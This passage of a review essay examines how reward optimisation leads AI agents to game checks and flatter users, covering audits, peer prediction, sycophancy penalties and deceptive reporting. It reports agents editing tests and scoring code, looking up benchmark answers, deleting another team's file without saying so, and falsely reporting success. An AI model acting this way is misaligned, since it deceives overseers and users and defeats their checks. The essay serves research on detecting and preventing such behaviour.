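Allowing more divergence than about $\ln M$ therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the results closely. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies, but both curves show rapidly diminishing returns from more ratings.

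Quality doesn't always fall after the peak. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies, with a standard penalty for drift. The gold score levelled off, and by the end of training, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain had no support from gold scores. They call this unsupported part *rent*, the economists' term for income gained by influencing the rules instead of producing anything.

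An average that stays level can hide large changes in behaviour. Neither proxy distinguished true statements from false ones. One rewarded displays of diligence, and agents trained on it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The share of ordinary factual questions they left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for one model and from 21% to 98% for another. The other proxy rewarded confident detail, and agents trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95% before training.

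### Limits on drift from the original model

The usual protection is to penalize the agent for drifting from the starting model. In OpenAI's experiments, this worked like stopping training early. The agent ended up closer to the starting model, but its quality at any given distance was no better. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings. If the result holds, the developer still needs some measure of true quality to decide how much drift to allow.

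A limit on drift can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error and examines how often very large errors occur. If the error exceeds any level $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, then one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. An agent that produces such answers one time in a hundred adds at least 10 to its average reward, yet its divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08 because nearly all its answers are the same as before. Rarer errors can add the same amount with even less divergence, about 0.00015 when the frequency of errors above a million rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. True quality hardly changes in either case.

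This happens when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are common enough for an agent to exploit them without incurring much penalty. If the error is light-tailed and unrelated to quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. They examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for texts with unusually high rewards, they found only texts so improbable that an agent would gain little by producing them. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice. In the bookkeeping example, error and quality are related because the less accurate agents write the confident summaries that earn undeserved reward.

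*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that an agent kept close to a bad starting model stays bad even if the reward is perfect. Suppose a bookkeeping agent spreads the cost of equipment correctly only 1% of the time, and the reward is higher by 1 when it does. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight $\tau = 1$, the optimal agent is correct 2.7% of the time. With $\tau = 1/4$, it is correct 36% of the time, but the weaker penalty also lets an agent exploit a flawed reward more.

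Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some recent developers have dropped the drift penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, partly because it slows training. The paper proposes steering training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in an answer, such as its formatting, changes the reward a lot. This worked better than the drift penalty in their tests, but they acknowledge that it may not help where the reward is wrong over a broad, flat region. An owner's general liking for confidence is probably an error of that kind.

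### Spot checks without peer prediction

A developer with some access to ground truth could combine it with peer prediction. Gao and colleagues, who showed that agents can profit from a shared cue, argue that this makes things worse. In both schemes they compare, a trusted evaluator checks each report with probability $p$ and pays the agent for agreeing. For unchecked reports, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other pays everyone the same flat amount. They prove that, for all the rules they examined, the peer prediction scheme needs at least as many checks as the flat payment scheme to make honesty the best outcome for every agent, even though it uses more information.

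Suppose agents are scored by the bonus-minus-penalty rule, and honest yes-or-no answers match each other, and the trusted evaluator's, 80% of the time. An honest agent then earns 0.3. Agents that all use the invoice number as a cue earn 0.5 when scored against one another but nothing when scored against the evaluator. Honest work takes effort worth 0.05.

- With flat pay, effort brings in an extra $0.3p$, so an agent works honestly if $0.3p > 0.05$. The evaluator has to check 17% of reports.
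- With peer prediction, honest agents each net 0.25, while agents that share the cue each earn $0.5(1-p)$. Honesty is better for the group only if the evaluator checks more than 50%.

Peer prediction rewards agents for coordinating, so the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of doing the work. Flat pay removes the reward for coordinating, so an agent's best choice no longer depends on what the others do.

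Xu, Zhang and colleagues dispute the general conclusion in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024). They rate each peer-prediction rule by the share of tasks an employer would have to check to motivate workers equally well. In earlier simulations by two of them, the best rules motivated workers as well as checking 20% of tasks, provided workers were already making a reasonable effort. Ground truth may also cost much more than a few extra reports. But Xu and colleagues assume that workers truthfully report whatever they observe and choose only how hard to work, which leaves out the shared cue that worried Gao and colleagues. Peer prediction may therefore work well for getting more effort from honest workers but poorly as a defence against agents that coordinate.

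### How much checking deters faking

Suppose an agent gains $g$ if a faked output passes and loses $L$ if a check exposes it. If the platform checks a fraction $p$ of outputs and every check is accurate, faking has an expected payoff of

$$(1-p)\,g - pL.$$

This is negative when

$$p > \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

If an agent gains 1 from an undetected fake and loses 9 when caught, the platform must check more than 10% of outputs to make faking unprofitable. Deterrence depends on the chance of catching a fake, as *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) makes explicit, so a checker who misses half the fakes they examine must check twice as many outputs.

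| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Checks needed if the checker catches every fake | If the checker misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% | impossible |
| 4 | more than 20% | more than 40% |
| 9 | more than 10% | more than 20% |
| 99 | more than 1% | more than 2% |

An agent that fakes results repeatedly is easier to catch. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the same inequality to a client who pays a contractor to train a model and later repeats part of the recorded work. If the client repeats 10 of 200 records, the penalty must be over 19 times the gain when the contractor falsified only one record, but 1.45 times is enough when the contractor falsified ten.

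Heavy penalties may not replace checking as well as the formula suggests. Xu and colleagues note that most real payment schemes can't take pay below zero, which limits the penalty. The checker also responds to incentives. Suppose each check costs 1 and catching a fake is worth 20 to the checker. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least 5% of outputs are fake. A heavier penalty makes agents fake less, so the checker checks less, and faking returns to 5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives this "paradox of penalties" for AI agents and the auditors that review them. A platform can avoid it by fixing the checking rate in advance.

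An agent in training learns from the penalties it receives, not by reading the rules and working out the odds. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this by auditing answers at random during training. An audited answer received its gold score instead of its proxy score, minus a fine if its rent was too high. They varied how often they audited and adjusted the fine to keep its expected size constant. Auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the agents' win rate by about four percentage points, while rare audits with heavy fines were barely better than none. Part of the improvement may have come from the tenfold increase in gold scores rather than from the fines, but either explanation favours frequent checks.

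In the same experiments, random audits were as efficient as audits aimed at suspicious answers. Under targeted audits, Wang, Du and colleagues found slightly more answers than expected just below the threshold for an audit, an early sign that agents can learn to evade a predictable rule.

### Work that is hard to check

Much of the work people give to agents has no quick or affordable check. A firm may learn whether a deduction was valid only when the tax authority examines its accounts years later, after the developer has replaced the model several times. Gao and colleagues reply that one can nearly always pay for a trusted opinion on a sample of the work. An experienced accountant can judge the deduction today and will usually be right. A platform can also ask clients for ratings once the results are known.

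But checking can be expensive. If checking a job costs as much as 20 jobs, checking 10% of them triples the cost of the work. Ranking good agents also takes many checks. To separate a bookkeeping agent that is right 84% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, a platform needs about 740 checks on each before the difference is twice its standard error. This is a good reason to keep ratings and peer comparisons as well, and to use checks mainly to measure how biased those signals are. And for some work, such as choosing the tone of a letter, there is no standard to check against except the client's opinion.

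Checkers also make mistakes. Missed fakes raise the required checking rate, and false accusations raise it further because they make honest work less attractive. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, a checker who catches 80% of fakes and wrongly penalises 10% of honest outputs must check about 14% of all outputs, compared with 10% for a perfect checker. Random errors are tolerable if the platform allows for them. A checker who shares the agents' misconception is a bigger problem, because an accountant who also thinks laptops are office supplies will approve all 20 mistakes.

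### Agents that cheat the check

Most checks on AI agents are automatic, and agents can game those too. In a December 2025 review, NIST, the US standards agency, listed several cases. The evaluation group METR saw models edit the tests or the scoring code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming bugs, users found agents searching a project's history for details of later versions of the code. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

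Cheating can make a checked score very misleading. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises that required finding a hidden piece of text, then audited the records of 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the exercises honestly. The other passes came from tricks such as finding published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. Explicit warnings against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

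Britain's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took forbidden shortcuts and, when asked afterwards, called this wrong less than half the time. The institute used another AI model to search the records for cheating. Because that model can miss cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

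The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, a security company, measures this in 25 scenarios with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes one of the cheats. An agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A check that measured only the free space would have passed the agent's work.

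These low rates for the best models suggest that training on checks doesn't have to lead to cheating. They don't show how often these models would cheat in other settings, particularly after further training against a check with a loophole. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated when they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, before they had any teammate's example to copy.

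Giving the judge the correct answers doesn't fully prevent gaming. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics, using a larger model with the correct answers as the judge. The small model still learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its real accuracy collapsed.

Supporters of checking can reply that a test is just another proxy if the agent can edit it or persuade the grader. They would keep the scoring system out of the agent's reach and have people inspect a random sample of the work that passed. People also miss things, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks and has a program detect when an agent uses one. This reliably measures how often agents exploit the planted loopholes, but agents may still find others.

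## Does approval track correctness once it is rewarded?

Sycophancy includes telling people what they want to hear as well as endorsing their false beliefs. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for its source in the comparisons that developers collect from human raters. According to Shapira and colleagues, they found that raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This preference may be mild, but its effect on training depends on how far a model shifts once it is rewarded for matching people's beliefs.

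### How people rate answers that side with them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

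Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. After the live chats, people who had talked to it were 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When asked to write to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Many participants described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so they weren't knowingly choosing flattery.

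These experiments included no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the affirmation may have been deserved. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people reward bad advice, although a forum's verdict is a weaker standard than a correct ledger.

The preference was also mild, at 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. Judging by the margin of error, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot about 59% of the time. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training on immediate satisfaction has already made models more sycophantic. They tested 11 models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases. That result is consistent with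 their suspicion but doesn't establish that the training caused the sycophancy.

### How training amplifies a preference

The theorem by Shapira and colleagues, introduced earlier, also gives the size of the change in sycophancy that ideal RLHF training would produce. Write $\beta$ for the strength of optimisation, which is $1/\tau$ in the earlier notation, and let $g$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the share of endorsing answers is then

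$$P_\beta(\text{endorse}) - P_{\text{ref}}(\text{endorse}) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the direction depends only on the sign of the covariance. Because $g$ has only two values, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the share of endorsing answers before training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of endorsing and correcting answers.

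Suppose an owner tells a bookkeeping agent that laptops are office supplies, and the agent agrees 30% of the time. The agent receives a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting the owner.

| Optimisation strength | Weight of endorsing answers | Weight of correcting answers | Share that endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 7.4 | 76% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means raters choose the endorsing answer 62% of the time. The weaker 59% preference estimated from the live chats would give a gap of about 0.36. With that gap, strength 4 would still raise endorsement from 30% to 65%.

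Training amplifies what the agent already does, so the result depends on how often it endorsed the error before training. If the agent knew the rule well and endorsed the error only 1% of the time, strength 4 would raise that to 7%.

When optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so endorsement becomes more common if endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With stronger optimisation, this *mean-gap* test can predict the wrong direction. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other tenth are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. The average reward for endorsement is then slightly lower than for correction, yet optimisation at strength 4 raises endorsement from 30% to 66%. Training quickly eliminates the fawning answers, and the tactful ones that remain have a higher reward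 than corrections.

### Where the bias comes from

The gap in average reward depends on *mixed pairs*, in which a rater chooses between an endorsing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$. Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' bias as the average log-odds of choosing endorsement:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right].$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, endorsing answers have the higher average reward if and only if $B$ is positive. If the model fits imperfectly, the bias must be large enough to outweigh the misfit. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

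A rater may favour an answer that endorses the user's view because endorsement seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's misconception. Because of the second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. They haven't tested this, but it matters a great deal for agents, because an owner's rating nearly always comes from the person who gave the instructions. An independent annotator might notice that the owner is wrong.

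To measure how often real reward models favour endorsing a user's mistaken belief, the researchers added such beliefs to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

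They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and rarer on the others. The same reward can therefore make a model more truthful about some misconceptions and less truthful about others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

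The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. The researchers instructed the model to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, and reward models may score an encouraging tone higher whatever the content. The reward models were also fairly small, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and commercial developers may have better ones.

### A penalty for agreement

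Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing endorsement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the laptop example this penalty is 0.5 at any strength, which makes the two rewards equal and keeps endorsement at 30%. It changes the result of ordinary RLHF less than any other way of preventing an increase, so the agent keeps as much as possible of what it learned from the ratings. It doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that prevents an increase on average.

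They prove these results but do not test the penalty in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several answers. Training is a harder test because the model can learn to agree in ways that the measure misses, such as by accepting a false premise without comment.

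The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. Penalising all agreement would teach the agent to contradict owners who are right. A developer could collect questions with known answers, train with the penalty on those and hope that the training generalises to other questions. The method therefore needs some ground truth, like the spot checks the fourth view recommends.

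### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as new uses of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

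Before the launch, the model did well on most offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

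The release began on April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to please people would do well on all three, so a good result could not show whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering. The testers noticed something was off because they judged the model by a different standard.

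The episode is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs ratings. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and doesn't describe a version trained with everything except the thumbs reward. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Meta's experiment with hearts isolates the effect of user feedback much better, because only the weight on hearts differed between versions.

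OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

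OpenAI later reported large reductions in sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the company's next major model, quotes figures from the *GPT-5 System Card*. On a set of test conversations, the sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The commentary welcomes this but raises the concern that training against obvious flattery will eventually produce a subtler kind that people don't notice.

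Users still wanted warmth, and some found GPT-5 too formal, so OpenAI added touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's forum, quotes the announcement and complains that "Great question!" now appeared where it hadn't before. This time OpenAI at least had a separate measure of sycophancy to compare with what users said they liked.

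OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had alignment tests that could block even internal use of a model. OpenAI introduced these tests as part of a response to the model's hacking ability, so they are not mainly a safeguard against flattery.

Sycophancy also remains common on some subjects. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of its model Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The company described these two subjects as exceptions. Developers can't easily check whether an answer about either subject is correct.

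### Training to win an audience

An agent may also need approval from people who are choosing between it and a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied whether training models to win this approval makes them more deceptive.

The researchers had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, and told them to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members who each picked one and explained why. In the simpler method, the researchers trained the model to imitate the winning message. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

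The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
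| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model added that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

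The paper's summary makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from one training method and the rise from the other. The 14% is also a relative increase from a low starting point. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number of misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be chance.

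Winning more often didn't always require more deception. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by traits such as age, education and income instead of by biographies. Win rates mostly rose by more, but on average the rate of election disinformation didn't change, and the models encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly less often. What a model learns from approval seems to depend heavily on who gives it.

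In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), real people said the trained Llama model's product description would make them more likely to buy than the original model's. The result with the simulated audience was similar. But people who bought the watch case could discover that it wasn't silicone and complain, and El and Zou acknowledge that such feedback might reduce deception.

### Can other rewards balance the ratings?

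Defenders of user feedback can accept all this and still argue that ratings are informative on average, so developers need only combine them with other rewards. Some evidence supports this. For most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward favoured correction. OpenAI still calls thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It also says that a stronger primary reward had kept sycophancy under control.

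Balancing works when the other reward scores the error lower than the correct answer. Suppose a developer gives owner ratings a weight of 0.2 and an accuracy score a weight of 0.8. As before, endorsing the owner's belief about laptops is rated 0.5 higher than correcting it. If the accuracy score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, correction scores 0.7 higher overall. At strength 4, endorsement then falls from 30% to under 3%.

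On a question that the accuracy score can't judge, both answers get the same accuracy score, and endorsement leads by 0.1. An optimisation strength of 4 then raises endorsement to 39%, and a strength of 20 raises it to 76%. Cutting the weight on ratings to a fifth means that reaching the same result takes five times the optimisation. A small weight therefore offers protection if training stops early, but training still pushes the model towards endorsement. That may be why even a weight of 0.1 on hearts made Meta's model say goodbye more often, since the other two scores apparently did little to discourage it.

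A second set of human ratings also does little to correct the first if it has the same bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, perhaps towards emotionally validating answers. Checking whether annotators agree would not reveal this shift. They propose a way to test the hypothesis but don't yet have evidence for it.

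Developers can instead penalise the bad behaviour directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tried this with models playing the prosecutor in historical criminal trials. Each prosecutor had three turns to persuade another model playing a juror. The prosecutor was given a fixed set of evidence, so invented evidence was easy to spot. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

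The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, moved a juror who began at 10% up by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror, but so were some legitimate ones, including logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between them.

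Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misconduct in a trial, such as fabricating evidence or pressuring the juror. This cut misconduct by more than half, but persuasiveness improved by about 27%, compared with about 75% without the penalty. The best compromise came from training the model on honest examples from a stronger model before applying the penalty. The effects of instructions and honest examples alone wore off as training continued, and the penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts.

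Teaching the models to recognise fabrications barely reduced their misconduct, even though they became almost perfect at identifying false claims when asked. The penalties worked better because they changed what earned a reward, but they required a judge that could compare every claim with the evidence. Wei and colleagues used the same model to impose the penalties and to count the remaining misconduct, so the improvement may look larger than it was if the models adopted tactics that the judge failed to recognise.

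## Can the rater see what the agent did?

A client who wrongly believes laptops are office supplies will mark down an agent for booking them as equipment, however closely they read the ledger. A sycophantic agent exploits mistaken beliefs like this one. But a client who knows laptops are equipment may still give a good rating to an agent that booked them as office supplies, because the agent's summary doesn't mention laptops and the client never opens the ledger. Better information could in principle fix the second client's rating, because that client already has the right standard.

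Raters lack information for different reasons. The rater may not see some of the agent's steps, as when a travel app shows the customer a cheerful message but not the failed request to the airline. Or the rater may see all the work but lack the time or expertise to judge it. Some consequences, such as a tax penalty two years later, arrive only after the rating.

### What a clean log is worth

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches an agent when raters see only part of its work. They assume that a rater guesses what happened from what they can observe, and rates the expected value. If $o$ is what the rater observes, $s$ is a possible full course of events and $G(s)$ is its true value, the rater's estimate is

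$$\hat{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

where $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the rater gives to $s$ after observing $o$. Training then favours whatever makes this estimate high.

In their example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0. If the installation fails and the owner sees the error, the owner will value it at 0. If the agent hides the error, the owner sees a clean log. An owner who thinks that 80% of clean logs mean success will value the installation at 8.

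Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They also describe *overjustification*, in which an agent makes good work look good by doing something the owner would rather it didn't, such as filling the screen with detailed logs. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, an agent that is best by the rater's estimates but not truly best must do at least one of the two.

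An owner who knew exactly how the agent behaves could correct for this. If installations fail half the time and the agent always hides the failures, a clean log is worth 5 on average, and that owner would value it at 5. But training keeps changing the agent, so the owner's idea of what a clean log means tends to be out of date.

Real agents leave much of their work out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

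Most of these omissions are harmless, since nobody wants a list of every file the agent opened. False claims about results are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work it had done. When developers later changed or removed an agent's code, the report from that session had been nearly as complete as reports from other sessions, so an incomplete report was almost no help in predicting problems.

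### A booking agent that learned to lie

In 2024, Williams and colleagues used four settings to test what a model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it can influence. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model with KTO, which learns from single labels, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

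| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To claim success or avoid the subject |
| Therapy-style chat | The user wants to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs | To encourage it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

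The therapy and politics results show an extreme form of sycophancy, since users got answers they preferred. In the booking setting, users also couldn't see whether the booking had failed. They tended to give a thumbs-down when the agent admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In other conversations it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather, or kept asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters.

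Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug abuse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users in which only a minority would, as few as 2%. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, so it could evidently use other differences between the groups.

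An average rating can't expose this, because it rises when each group gets the answers it rewards. Reading a sample of conversations can also miss it. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity don't reproduce the cues that trigger the behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on these tests as the original, and scores often didn't change even when every user rewarded harmful answers.

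The researchers tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which would make the problem harder to find.

The other was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the agent from claiming false success, but the agent instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was poor at recognising. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn to give harmful answers from the borderline cases that got through.

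### Would real users teach the same lesson?

All of this feedback came from language models that the researchers had told how to react. Real users are less consistent, and most of them never rate anything. Williams and colleagues reply that a model can learn to target users who reward harmful answers even if those users are a small minority. They add that an experiment on real users would be costly and could be unethical.

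Their reply makes a convincing case that such users exist, but a weaker one about how easily training would find them. If one message in a thousand gets a reaction, as with Meta's hearts, and 2% of the reactions come from vulnerable users, a million messages contain only about 20 examples to learn from. But a large company handles far more than a million messages, so sparse feedback may only slow the process down.

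Data from real users gives the reply some support. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI system to search conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Subject matter may explain part of the difference, since these conversations are more often about relationships and lifestyle, where people may rate more generously.

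### Convincing people of wrong answers

The best evidence with real evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two kinds of task, then paid people to judge whether the models' answers were right, with a bonus for judging correctly.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot, the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers imitated them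 by rewarding programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
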